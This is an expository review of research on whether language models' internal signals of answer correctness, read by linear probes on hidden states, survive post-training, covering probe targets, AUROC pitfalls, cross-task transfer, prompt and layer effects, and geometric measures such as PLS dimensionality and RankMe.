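# Are language models' internal signals of answer reliability fixed in pretraining or shaped by later training?

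## What it means for a reliability signal to be fixed or changed

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. While producing an answer, it computes long lists of internal numbers, which carry information about whether the answer is likely to be wrong. This information is the model's reliability signal. A very simple classifier can often read the signal, and sometimes flags errors better than the model's own confidence does. Developers train these models in a long stage called pretraining, followed by several shorter stages, and it is an open question which stage shapes the signal. Pretraining may fix the signal, so that later training changes only how the model expresses its answers. Or later training may strengthen the signal, weaken it, or move it to where an existing classifier no longer detects it.

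### Reading the signal from one answer

*LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) uses the example question "What is the capital of Connecticut?" A model might answer correctly with Hartford or incorrectly with New Haven. Either way, it passes the text through a stack of layers, and at each layer it computes a vector of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token position. A hidden state can draw on earlier positions in the text but not on later ones. The two models in Azaria and Mitchell's *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023) each had 32 layers, and each hidden state held 4,096 numbers.

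To build a detector, a researcher puts many such questions to the model, compares each reply with the reference answer, and marks it 1 for right or 0 for wrong. The researcher then saves the hidden state at one layer and one token, and fits a small classifier, a probe, that predicts the mark from the hidden state. The model itself stays frozen. A linear probe computes

p(correct) = σ(w · h + b),

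where h is the hidden state, w holds one weight for each number in h, b is an offset, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1.

Detectors are usually scored by AUROC, the chance that the detector ranks a randomly chosen error as more suspect than a randomly chosen correct answer. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A probe's score can depend a lot on which token it reads. On trivia questions answered by Mistral-7b-instruct, Orgad and colleagues' probe scored 0.71 at the last token of the reply and 0.85 at the token that carries the answer ("Hartford"). Among the detectors they compared that used only the model's output probabilities, the best scored 0.75.

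A probe's weights w also define a direction in the space of hidden states. The simplest way to find such a direction is to subtract the average hidden state of the wrong cases from that of the right cases. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, prefer this method to logistic regression, the standard way to fit a probe. Logistic regression adjusts the weights to avoid interference from any other feature that overlaps with truth, so the probe can classify well and still miss the direction along which truth varies. Two equally accurate probes may therefore point in different directions, and a difference between two probes is not enough to conclude that a direction has moved.

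AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, while calibration depends on their values. When a model is well calibrated, about 70% of the answers to which it gives 70% confidence are right. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) found that a model's confidence was badly miscalibrated after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a form of later training that rewards replies people like. The same temperature adjustment, dividing the model's raw scores by 2.5 before they become probabilities, largely corrected this on three evaluations. For a true/false judgment, this rescaling cannot change the ranking, so poor calibration after later training does not prove that the signal is gone.

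### The stages of training

Olmo 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, shows the whole sequence. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of text, then "midtraining" on 100 billion tokens chosen for mathematics, code and question answering, then a short stage on long documents. What comes out is the base model. Everything after that is post-training, and for the reasoning version of Olmo 3 it has three steps:

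- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The model goes on predicting the next token, now on pairs of prompts and good responses, as *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for detecting training data, defines it.
- Direct preference optimization (DPO). The model trains on pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced the method as a simpler substitute for RLHF, which first fits a separate model of human preferences and then optimizes against it.
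- Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model earns a reward only when an automatic check confirms its answer. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, introduced it for tasks such as mathematics and precise instruction following. Applied to the running example, a reply that names Hartford earns the reward and one that names New Haven earns nothing.

RLVR trains a model on whether its answers are correct, whereas SFT trains it to imitate given responses and DPO trains it to follow preferences. RLVR is therefore the stage most likely to act directly on whatever separates right answers from wrong ones, if any stage does.

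Base training of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 took about 47 days, and post-training took about 9. The boundary between them is blurry, though, because Ettinger and colleagues deliberately put instruction data and worked reasoning into midtraining. A study that starts from the finished base model therefore attributes that material's effects to pretraining. Both teams released checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) from the end of each stage, so outsiders can compare the stages themselves.

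### Three claims in the word "fixed"

The claim that post-training leaves the signal fixed could mean any of three things. The first, about decodability, is that a new probe fitted to the post-trained model does as well as a new probe did on the base model. The second, about direction, is that the base model's probe, without refitting, still works about as well on the post-trained model as a new one. The third, about readout, is that the model's answers and confidence depend on the signal as they did before.

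A toy example shows that each can fail alone. Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers, which average (1, 0) when the answer is right and (−1, 0) when it is wrong, each with a standard deviation of 1. The model's confidence rises with the first number and does not depend on the second. A probe on this model and the model's confidence then both have an AUROC of 0.92. Now suppose post-training changes something, but the model still gets the same questions right.

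| What post-training does | Refitted probe | Old probe | Model's confidence | What fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves the averages to (0, 1) and (0, −1); confidence now follows the second number | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.92 | Direction |
| Leaves the averages alone; confidence now follows the second number | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.50 | Readout |
| Shrinks the averages to (0.3, 0) and (−0.3, 0); confidence still follows the first number | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.66 | Decodability |

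In the last row, the signal is weaker, but the old probe still works as well as any new one, and the confidence still follows the same number in the same way.

Real changes will be less clear-cut. If the two averages turn by 45 degrees instead of 90, the old probe still scores 0.84, which might pass for no change unless it is compared with the refitted probe's 0.92. A working detector also needs a cut-off, and AUROC does not depend on where the cut-off is set. If training shifts every hidden state by the same amount, the old probe ranks answers exactly as before but may put all of them on the same side of the cut-off. Azaria and Mitchell had a similar problem without any retraining when they moved their classifier from statements they had compiled to sentences generated by the model. With the cut-off at 0.5, the classifier for one late layer was right 64% of the time. With a cut-off of about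 0.88, chosen on a held-out part of the sentences, it was right on 71% of the rest.

In real models too, a probe can recover information that the model's answers don't reflect. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, tested whether models can judge statements that contain the word "not". Probes recovered the truth of these statements at or near ceiling in every model, base or post-trained, but several base models did not use this information in their answers until after post-training. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, found a gap within a single checkpoint of GPT-J, an older open model. It judged a set of factual claims with 50.4% accuracy, about chance, while a linear probe on the same checkpoint reached 71.0%. They also warn that a successful probe does not show that the model uses what the probe finds.

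### How the question arose

In an influential study, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic asked models of up to 52 billion parameters to propose an answer and then state the probability that it was true. They also trained models to predict, from the question alone, whether they would answer correctly, using 30 sampled answers per question as the reference. The predictor had an AUROC of 0.86 on new trivia questions, but 0.61 on a word-prediction task it had not trained on. Because the researchers fine-tuned the entire model along with the added predictor, the result shows that a model can learn to forecast its errors, but not how much of that forecast could have been read from the model before fine-tuning.

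Azaria and Mitchell kept the model frozen. They assembled 6,084 true and false statements on six topics, trained a classifier on the model's activations for five topics, and tested it on the sixth. Average accuracy at each model's best layer was 71% for OPT-6.7b and 83% for LLaMA2-7b, while prompting OPT-6.7b with a few worked examples reached at most 56%. Because the classifier was a neural network with three hidden layers, its accuracy shows that the activations contain information about whether a statement is true, but little about the geometry of that information.

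Marks and Tegmark found that true and false statements are linearly separable in the hidden states of LLaMA-2 models. Critics had shown that earlier probes failed on sentences containing "not", and those probes may have been detecting how probable a sentence was instead of whether it was true. Marks and Tegmark therefore included negated statements, for which truth and probability diverge. For negated claims about cities, truth correlated at −0.63 with the probability that the largest model assigned to the sentence. When they copied hidden states from a prompt about Toronto being in Canada into one about Chicago being in Canada, the model's verdict shifted toward "true", which shows that some of those states influence the verdict.

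Orgad and colleagues again studied models' own answers, using ten datasets and four models. Their probes rarely generalized between tasks that require different skills, at least after they subtracted what could be predicted from output probabilities alone. Yet when they used a probe to choose among 30 sampled answers to a question, accuracy rose, by 30 to 40 percentage points in some categories of error. Two of the models were base models and the other two were their instruction-tuned versions. Because each model got its own probe, the study tested whether the signal could be decoded from each one, but not whether its direction stayed the same after tuning. Some of these early studies tested statements supplied from outside and others tested the model's own answers, and a signal that works for one may not work for the other.

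### The two positions

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which formats to use with people. As evidence, they fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on 1,000 examples. Human judges found its responses at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and at least as good as those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, in 65%.

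None of that involves hidden states, so applying it to a reliability signal takes a further step. Laubrock takes that step explicitly, reasoning that if the hypothesis is right, post-training should leave a model's internal representations largely intact and change how the model turns them into answers. The signal's decodability and direction would persist, but its readout could change.

The evidence for the superficial alignment hypothesis is narrower than the claim. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) objects that *LIMA* and its successors mostly tested chat, where stylistic changes can improve results considerably. This leaves open whether the hypothesis holds for reasoning and learning new facts. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) isolates the superficial part of the change and finds that it accounts for much of the change,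 especially in safety and avoiding toxic language, but not all of it. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) attribute part of the disagreement to undefined words such as "knowledge". They instead measure the length of the shortest program that, given the model's weights, reaches a chosen score on a task. Pretrained models could reach strong scores on their tasks, but sometimes only with programs of up to gigabytes, and post-training cut the length by several orders of magnitude. They measured tasks, not probes, but by analogy a reliability signal could be present in a base model and still be so hard to extract that it becomes usable in practice only after post-training.

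The opposing position is that later training stages change the signal itself, which they could do without adding much knowledge. Post-training changes the weights that produce the hidden states, and its objectives do not specifically preserve the direction a probe relies on. Work on a related signal suggests that post-training can also strengthen an existing one. Laubrock cites work by Heidari and colleagues in which a base model already represented whether it was being evaluated, and supervised fine-tuning made that representation stronger. Some evidence fits either position. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the small model GPT2-XL on correct question–answer pairs, its answers beat a probe on the original model by 6.9 and 4.0 percentage points on two datasets and lost by 1.7 on a third. Fine-tuning may have drawn out information that a linear probe could not read, or it may have created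 new information.

Another, simpler reason to expect change is that a reliability signal for a model's own answers is defined by its errors, which post-training changes. If the base model answers New Haven and the post-trained model answers Hartford, the label for that question changes from wrong to right. A probe trained on the base model can then score worse even though the geometry it relied on hasn't changed. Testing on fixed true/false statements avoids this problem but measures a different target.

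Anyone who runs an error detector needs to know whether it must be rebuilt after each stage of training. If the direction stays the same, a probe fitted to the base model keeps working, though it may need a new cut-off. If only decodability survives, the developer has to collect the new model's answers, label them and refit the probe. That can mean many refits, since teams like the one behind Olmo 3 run each post-training stage several times with different settings. If decodability drops, refitting will not restore the old accuracy. If post-training improves the readout until the model's own confidence tracks its errors as well as the probe does, the detector still works but there is little reason to keep it.

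## Choosing which kind of error to detect

A probe learns to predict whatever its labels mark. Studies that report "truth" or "correctness" in hidden states use labels that mark different things, and post-training could change one of these signals without changing another. The choice of target also affects how hard it is to compare checkpoints, because some labels change when the model does.

### What the labels mark

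| Target | What the label requires | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Truth of a given statement | A reference verdict on each statement, the same for every model | The errors the model itself makes |
| Correctness of the model's own answer, read after it | Answers from each checkpoint, graded against a reference | Errors in open-ended answers that have no reference |
| Correctness of the model's own answer, predicted before it | The same graded answers, with hidden states from the end of the question | Differences between two answers to one question |
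| An error planted in a reasoning chain | A worked solution in which the researcher alters a step | Whether the final answer goes wrong |
| High loss on a token | Any text; loss is high where the model gave the actual next token a low probability | Whether the token is true |

Researchers have to label a model's own answers again for every checkpoint, but these labels mark the errors that a deployed detector has to catch.

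A probe that reads the hidden state before the answer may pick up little more than how hard the question is. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) tested this in *No Answer Needed* on six open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. They recorded the hidden state at the last token of each question and used the difference between the averages for right and wrong answers as their probe. For comparison, they trained a classifier that used only a separate model's numerical summary of the question's text. On new questions from TriviaQA, the trivia dataset used for training, the text classifier predicted correctness better than the probe for five of the six models.

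Planted errors have a different weakness, which is that a probe can detect them without being able to predict wrong answers. One probe in *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk, 2026) detected them almost perfectly but did no better than chance at predicting whether the final answer would be wrong. Token loss needs no grading, but how likely a word is doesn't determine whether it is true.

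A probe can also target the model's own verdict on its answer, which is easy to confuse with whether the answer is correct. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, had Google's Gemma 3 27B answer trivia questions, then showed it each of its answers and asked whether the answer was correct. A probe on the model's activations at the line break just after the answer predicted this yes/no verdict with an AUROC of 0.986. But Gemma answered yes for 68% of its wrong answers. The probe's score correlated at 0.91 with the strength of the verdict and at only 0.46 with actual correctness, so it mostly tracks the verdict. If post-training made the model more likely to say that its wrong answers are wrong, the score of a probe for the verdict would change even if the model's internal information about correctness stayed the same.

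Kumaran and colleagues also fitted a probe for how reliably the model could answer each question, which they estimated from 20 sampled answers. At the same layer, this probe's weights were almost exactly perpendicular to those of the verdict probe. The model therefore seems to represent how reliably it can answer a question separately from its verdict on a particular answer.

### Transfer between tasks

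Even with one target, the signal can differ between tasks. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues applied the direction they had fitted on TriviaQA, without refitting, to five other sets of questions. The ranges below cover the six models.

| Test questions | AUROC, hidden-state direction | AUROC, question text only |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (new questions) | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 |
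| Countries of cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 |

The direction transfers to other factual questions better than the text classifier does, which is good evidence that it captures more than the difficulty of trivia. It is close to useless on GSM8K. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that factual and arithmetic correctness may have separate directions, but their result for simple arithmetic is evidence against that division. GSM8K problems differ from "What is 5 plus 2?" mainly in needing several steps.

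Part of the trouble may be that the signal at the end of a word problem is weak. A classifier based on a direction fitted to GSM8K itself was 65–67% accurate, against 50% for the one from TriviaQA. (These figures appear to weight right and wrong answers equally, so 50% is chance.) The GSM8K direction, which differs from the TriviaQA one, therefore carries only a little information about success.

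Reading the hidden state later seems to help. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) gave a small Gemma model three-digit additions and read its state at the equals sign, just before the result. Most of their detectors predicted with over 90% accuracy whether the first digit would be right. Several decoded both the digit the model was about to write and the correct digit, and flagged a mismatch. Probes trained on these isolated sums kept an accuracy above 80% on individual steps of addition-only GSM8K problems. So a probe can transfer to GSM8K if the operation and the reading position match, although these detectors are more complicated than a single direction.

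In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) compared directions across tasks in five models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. The tasks were school science questions (ARC-Challenge), school biology questions (from the MMLU benchmark) and TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model avoids confidently wrong answers. For each task, they used ready-made multiple-choice answers and calculated the direction as the average difference between hidden states after the right option and after the wrong ones. The largest cosine between tasks was 0.31, and most were below 0.17. A cosine of 1 means two directions coincide, and 0 means they are at right angles.

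In the three smaller models, choosing TruthfulQA answers with the science direction beat a baseline of choosing the answer to which the model assigns the highest probability by 5 to 13 percentage points. A direction fitted to TruthfulQA beat the same baseline by 38 to 45 points. On a test of plausible sentence endings, the science direction did worse than the baseline by 11 to 27 points.

However, these cosines probably exaggerate how separate the directions are. In the smallest Qwen model, the science and biology directions had a cosine below 0.16, yet the science direction raised biology accuracy by 20 points, while biology's own direction did not raise it at all. Armstrong and colleagues attribute this to the small and partly ambiguous set of biology examples. A noisy estimate of a direction has a low cosine with almost any other direction, including a better estimate of the same one.

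Kumaran and colleagues found a similar mismatch between angle and transfer. Their second task, MNLI, is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The verdict probes for MNLI and TriviaQA had a cosine of only 0.13, yet the MNLI probe scored 0.934 on TriviaQA, not far below the 0.986 of TriviaQA's own probe. Transfer nearly failed in the other direction, with the TriviaQA probe scoring 0.587 on MNLI, compared with 0.868 for MNLI's own probe. The researchers suggest that the MNLI probe captures a general feature and the TriviaQA probe a more specific one. Testing only one direction would have suggested either that the signal is general or that it is specific to the task, depending on the direction.

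Training a probe on a wider mix of tasks may not produce a general direction. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) trained probes on every task except the one under test and still found large drops in performance. For a comparison of training stages, it seems safer to fit and test probes within each task and report the tasks separately. If a probe trained on a base model's trivia answers fails on a post-trained model's mathematics, the change of task may explain the failure, so the result is weak evidence about post-training.

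### The prompt can move the direction

The direction a probe finds also depends on the prompt around the statement. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, fitted probes to the same true and false statements under two prompts. One contained only the statement, such as "The city of Paris is in France." The other first asked whether the statement was correct. For simple facts about cities, the two probes were almost at right angles. Probes fitted with differently worded requests to judge the statement were closely aligned, so the presence of a request seems to matter more than its wording. The two prompts ended in different tokens, but a control with the same final token gave consistent results.

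A base model and its post-trained version should therefore be compared on identical text. Post-trained models usually receive questions in a chat format and base models in plain text. If each model gets its usual format, the base model's probe could fail on the post-trained model because of the prompt alone. Running the post-trained model with both formats also helps, because the distance its direction moves between them gives a scale for judging any movement between checkpoints. Poulis and colleagues tested only instruction-tuned models, so a base model's direction may be more or less sensitive to the prompt than theirs.

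The choice of layer needs the same care. In the early layers of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, a probe trained on plain statements about cities was nearly perfect on new ones, but its AUROC on statements with "not" was close to 0, meaning it ranked nearly every false statement above the true ones. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both. A comparison at one early layer might therefore measure how the model represents the word "not" instead of how it represents truth.

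### When training changes the errors

Even when the task, prompt and layer are fixed and the target is the correctness of the model's own answers, post-training changes which answers are wrong. If some kinds of error disappear faster than others, AUROC can change a lot. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026), a study of errors in models' calls to external tools, describes AUROC as reliable for comparing models with different error rates, because the balance of right and wrong cases does not affect it. That is true if errors become rarer but the mix of error types stays the same.

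The reason is that AUROC is an average over errors. For each error, take the share of correct answers that the detector ranks as less suspect, then average these shares. When the errors fall into groups,

pooled AUROC = (share of errors in group 1 × AUROC for group 1) + (share in group 2 × AUROC for group 2) + …

Suppose a base model makes 500 errors. Of these, 300 are easy for the detector to catch, with an AUROC of 0.90 against the correct answers, and 200 are hard, with an AUROC of 0.60. The pooled AUROC is (300 × 0.90 + 200 × 0.60) / 500 = 0.78. Training then removes 200 of the easy errors, but the hidden states of the remaining errors and the distribution of the detector's scores on correct answers stay the same.

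| | Easy errors (0.90) | Hard errors (0.60) | Pooled AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 300 | 200 | 0.78 |
| Training removes 200 easy errors | 100 | 200 | 0.70 |
| Training removes 150 hard errors instead | 300 | 50 | 0.86 |

In both cases, the detector separates each kind of error from correct answers exactly as well as it did before training. But a researcher who saw only the last column might report that training weakened the signal in one case and strengthened it in the other.

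The effect can be larger than the table shows, because the table is based on the assumption that newly correct answers score like other correct answers. If a probe reads the model's state before it answers, training might change the answer without changing that state. The 200 repaired questions would then keep their high suspicion scores and count as false alarms. If the base model had 500 correct answers, and the scores in each group follow bell curves of equal width, the pooled AUROC would drop to 0.58.

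Gaps as wide as the one between 0.90 and 0.60 occur in practice. Orgad and colleagues found that, for Mistral-7B, a detector using only the lowest token score in the answer reached 0.80 on TriviaQA and 0.48 on mathematics. This detector reads the output rather than the hidden states, but its results show how much the difficulty of spotting errors can vary between tasks.

Refitting the probe does not solve this. A new probe learns from the new mix of errors, so its direction may change, and a researcher could then mistake a change in the errors for a change in the geometry. Reporting AUROC separately for each kind of question helps, provided the researcher defines the kinds in advance and without using the detector's scores.

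### Keeping the errors the same

Fixed statements are the simplest remedy, but they may reveal little about the model's own errors. Armstrong and colleagues used their science direction to choose among five trivia answers that a model had generated. This gave 35.3% accuracy, compared with 36.0% for the model's default answer and 46.7% for always choosing a correct answer when one was available. They attribute the failure to the different format of the answers, but the task had also changed, so the cause is uncertain.

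The wording of ready-made statements can also reveal their labels. *PARALLAX* (2026), which looks for such flaws in hallucination benchmarks, compares each high-scoring detector with a baseline that uses only the surface text. If the gap between their scores is below 0.05, it treats the high score as a possible artifact.

Another option is to keep only the questions on which both checkpoints give the same answer. In the worked example, this leaves the 500 original correct answers and 300 errors. The base model's AUROC on this set is also 0.70, so the false drop disappears. But this method discards every question on which training changed the answer, which may be where the signal changed most. Each added checkpoint also leaves fewer questions to compare.

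AUROC is very imprecise on small sets of correct or incorrect answers. *Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026) compared four detectors on two small models that answered only 5 and 12 of 200 trivia questions correctly. The 95% intervals were 0.13 to 0.36 wide, and all four detectors scored between 0.86 and 0.89 on one of the models, so their order there means little. For an AUROC of 0.70, a standard approximation gives a margin of about ±0.04 with 300 errors and 500 correct answers. With 30 errors and 50 correct answers, the margin is about ±0.12, larger than the false drop in the example.

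The third remedy is replay. One checkpoint generates the answers and the researcher grades them once, then records each checkpoint's hidden states as it reads the same questions and answers. This keeps all the questions and fixes the labels, and reading a text takes less compute than generating one. However, every other checkpoint is then reading answers it didn't generate. Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma's verdicts separated right answers from wrong ones better when the wrong answers came from elsewhere. They measured this with d′, which is 0 when a model endorses right and wrong answers equally often. It was 1.67 for Gemma's own answers and between 2.57 and 5.08 with the outside wrong answers, depending on how implausible they were.

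Replay can therefore make the later checkpoint look better at detecting errors than it is. If the base model wrote New Haven and the post-trained model has learned to answer Hartford, the post-trained model is being tested on a mistake it would no longer make. A researcher can expose this bias by generating a set of answers from each checkpoint and replaying both sets through both models. Replay is also of little use for predictions made before the answer. The hidden state at that point depends only on the question, so a probe on the later model would be predicting the base model's mistakes rather than its own.

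These remedies have different weaknesses, so it makes sense to run more than one. If AUROC drops on freshly generated answers but not on matched questions or in replay, the change in errors is the likely cause. If it drops in all three under the same prompt, a change in the hidden states becomes much more plausible.

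## Measuring the geometry and relating it to error detection

When a comparison holds the errors fixed, a change in AUROC suggests that the hidden states changed, and the next step is to measure how. Some measures describe the signal, meaning how far apart the hidden states for right and wrong answers lie and along which directions. Others describe the overall distribution of hidden states and need no correctness labels. Training can change either the signal or the distribution with little or no change in the other.

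### Geometry of the signal

The basic measure is the vector from the average hidden state of the wrong answers to the average for the right ones. Its length is hard to interpret alone, because doubling every hidden state doubles it without making errors any easier to detect. It is better to compare the gap with the spread. A researcher projects each hidden state onto a direction, which gives each answer a single score, and computes

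s = (gap between the two average scores) / (standard deviation of the scores within a class).

If the scores in both classes follow bell curves of equal width, AUROC = Φ(s/√2), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. In the earlier toy example, the averages were 2 apart and the standard deviation was 1, so s = 2 and the AUROC is 0.92.

A single direction may not capture the whole signal, so researchers can use partial least squares (PLS) to find a series of directions, each chosen to vary as closely as possible with the labels. They fit a probe to the first direction, then to the first two, and so on. The dimension of the signal is taken to be the number of directions at which AUROC on new questions peaks. With right/wrong labels, the first PLS direction is the difference between the averages for right and wrong answers. Later directions can improve the probe even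 if they contain no information about correctness, because a direction that shares the first one's noise lets the probe subtract that noise. A peak at five directions therefore doesn't show that the model represents correctness in five separate ways.

Probe accuracy can also hit a ceiling. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) followed a small OLMo model through its first 36,000 steps of pretraining. A probe that separated morally loaded sentences from neutral ones reached about 95% accuracy by step 4,000 and then barely changed. The paper proposes measuring fragility by adding random noise to the hidden states at levels of 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3 and 10, and recording the lowest level at which the probe's accuracy falls below 60%. This level, the critical noise, is lower for more fragile signals. In one test, the probe's best accuracy was 74–75% after fine-tuning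 on any of three kinds of text. But the average critical noise was 5.6 after training on bare moral statements such as "Stealing is wrong", compared with 6.9 and 7.4 after training on the two more natural kinds.

Fragility depends on the scale of the hidden states. In the toy example, the critical noise on this grid is 10. Halving every hidden state lowers it to 3, although the AUROC is still 0.92. In the OLMo model, hidden states were about eight times larger in late layers than in early ones. Late layers tolerated 7 to 15 times as much noise in raw units, but only about twice as much after rescaling. Rescaling also removed much of the apparent change in fragility late in training. Reblitz-Richardson considers raw noise levels safe for comparisons within a layer, but post-training could change a layer's scale, so it seems wise to rescale when comparing checkpoints. The fragility tests covered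 moral language, so it is unclear how well the measure works for answer errors.

### Geometry of the whole space

To describe the whole cloud, a researcher runs many texts through the model, saves one hidden state per text, and computes the covariance matrix. Its eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, … give the variance along each of the cloud's main axes. Dividing each eigenvalue by their total gives shares p₁, p₂, …, and the effective rank, called RankMe, is

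RankMe = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

The sum, with its minus sign, is the entropy of the shares. If two axes carry 90% and 10% of the variance, the entropy is 0.325 and RankMe is 1.38. If they carry half each, RankMe is 2. Some versions use singular values, which are proportional to the square roots of these eigenvalues. The 90% and 10% shares then become 75% and 25%, and RankMe is 1.75, so values from the two versions aren't comparable.

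A second measure, αReQ, describes how fast the eigenvalues decay, using the exponent α in λᵢ ∝ i^(−α). With α = 1, the tenth axis has a tenth of the first axis's variance, and with α = 2 it has a hundredth. A larger α therefore usually goes with a lower RankMe.

Neither measure uses the labels, and the toy example shows why that matters. Suppose the model answers half the questions correctly.

| Change to the hidden states | RankMe | AUROC, refitted probe |
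|---|---|---|
| None | 1.89 | 0.92 |
| The signal moves from the first number to the second | 1.89 | 0.92 |
| The averages shrink from ±1 to ±0.3 | 2.00 | 0.66 |
| The variance of the second number falls from 1 to 0.1 | 1.21 | 0.92 |

In the second row, the signal rotates by 90 degrees, which would make the old probe fail, but RankMe does not change. The largest drop in RankMe, in the last row, has no effect on detection.

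### A low-dimensional signal in eleven models

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed account of the signal's geometry in *The Confidence Manifold*. They tested 11 models from five families, from GPT-2 with 124 million parameters to a Qwen model with 14 billion. Each model read supplied correct and incorrect answers to the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, and a probe used the hidden state at the last token to predict whether the supplied answer was correct. At each model's best layer, the probes scored between 0.80 and 0.97 on new questions.

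For all 11 models, PLS peaked at 2 to 8 dimensions and did worse with 32. These are four of them:

| Model | 1 dimension | Peak | 32 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124M) | 0.718 | 0.758 (3 dimensions) | 0.621 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.828 | 0.896 (5 dimensions) | 0.843 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.895 | 0.931 (2 dimensions) | 0.890 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.927 | 0.951 (2 dimensions) | 0.939 |

The first direction accounts for most of the probe's performance, and the others add only 0.02 to 0.07. The best number of dimensions also varies more than the headline range suggests. In a separate run on Qwen2-7B, performance peaked at 12 dimensions on TruthfulQA, although 8 did almost as well, and at 2, 3 and 5 on three other datasets. Cho and colleagues attribute the decline after the peak to the probe fitting noise when the number of labels is fixed. If so, the peak depends partly on the number of labels, and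 a fair comparison of two checkpoints must use the same number for both.

Within this small space, a trained probe is barely necessary. If μ_c and μ_i are the averages for correct and incorrect answers, a new hidden state x gets the score

exp(−‖x − μ_c‖) / [exp(−‖x − μ_c‖) + exp(−‖x − μ_i‖)],

which is high when x lies closer to the correct average. In the nine models on which Cho and colleagues compared classifiers, this rule came within 0.02 of the linear probe. It scored between 0.77 and 0.92, and about 0.89 and 0.90 on the two models with 7 billion parameters. Giving each class two or three averages instead of one made detection slightly worse on Qwen2-7B, which suggests that right and wrong answers each form a single cluster.

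The rule needs few labels, so a researcher can easily refit it at every checkpoint. On Qwen2-7B it reached 0.78 with 25 labels, 0.87 with 100 and 0.91 with 400. Without PLS, the distance rule scored between 0.72 and 0.91 when each number in the hidden state was scaled to have the same spread. On unscaled hidden states it fell to 0.47 for GPT-2, because a few very large numbers dominated the distances.

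Cho and colleagues also tested how many dimensions matter causally. They used distributed alignment search, which learns a rotation of the hidden states such that swapping a few coordinates between a right and a wrong case flips a prediction. Performance peaked at 1 to 5 dimensions in the five models they tested, but a single dimension was always within about 0.01 of the peak. The language model does not run during the search, so the prediction that flips comes from a classifier trained on saved hidden states. The result therefore limits how many dimensions a detector needs, but it is weak evidence about how many the model uses.

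Steering changes the model's answers. While Qwen2-7B generated answers to 617 new questions, the researchers added a multiple of the probe's direction to its hidden states at every token. The error rate was 56% without steering, 61% with the strongest push toward "incorrect" and 52% with the strongest push toward "correct", a swing of 9.1 percentage points. Steering along a random direction and along one perpendicular to the probe's each moved the error rate by less than 1 point. Across six models, the swing ranged from 2.8 to 10.0 points. The 2.8-point swing, in a Gemma model, is not convincing because the perpendicular direction moved the error rate by 4.5 points the other way.

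The grading weakens this evidence. An answer counted as correct if it shared more words with TruthfulQA's correct answers than with its incorrect ones. In a separate experiment, Cho and colleagues found that this method agreed poorly with a language model acting as judge, so they chose not to report AUROC for freely generated answers. The steering results are open to the same doubt, since steering may have made the answers sound more like TruthfulQA's correct answers without making them more accurate.

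The study can't separate the effects of post-training from those of model size, because every model with fewer than 1 billion parameters was a base model and every larger one was instruction-tuned. A probe trained only on TruthfulQA scored 0.39–0.66 on three other datasets. Training on several datasets at once raised this to 0.73–0.91 in the instruction-tuned models, but only to 0.50–0.56 in the GPT-2 models. Post-training might have made the signal more consistent across tasks, but the difference in size could explain the result just as well.

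### Are the output baselines fair?

On TruthfulQA, the probes scored 0.80–0.94 across the four models compared, well above three measures of output uncertainty. P(True), the probability the model gives to "yes" when asked whether an answer is correct, scored 0.44–0.64. Token entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many next tokens, scored 0.51–0.52. Semantic entropy, which measures how much several sampled answers differ in meaning, scored 0.55–0.60.

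This comparison favors the probes, which were trained on labeled TruthfulQA answers, while the output measures used no labels. Semantic entropy tests whether a model's own answers agree with each other, so it is poorly suited to ranking two supplied answers to the same question. The probability the model assigns to the words of the supplied answer is a more natural comparison. Cho and colleagues list it among their baselines but leave it out of their main comparison. P(True) also seems sensitive to the setup, since it scored 0.64 for Qwen2-7B in one comparison on TruthfulQA and 0.48 in another.

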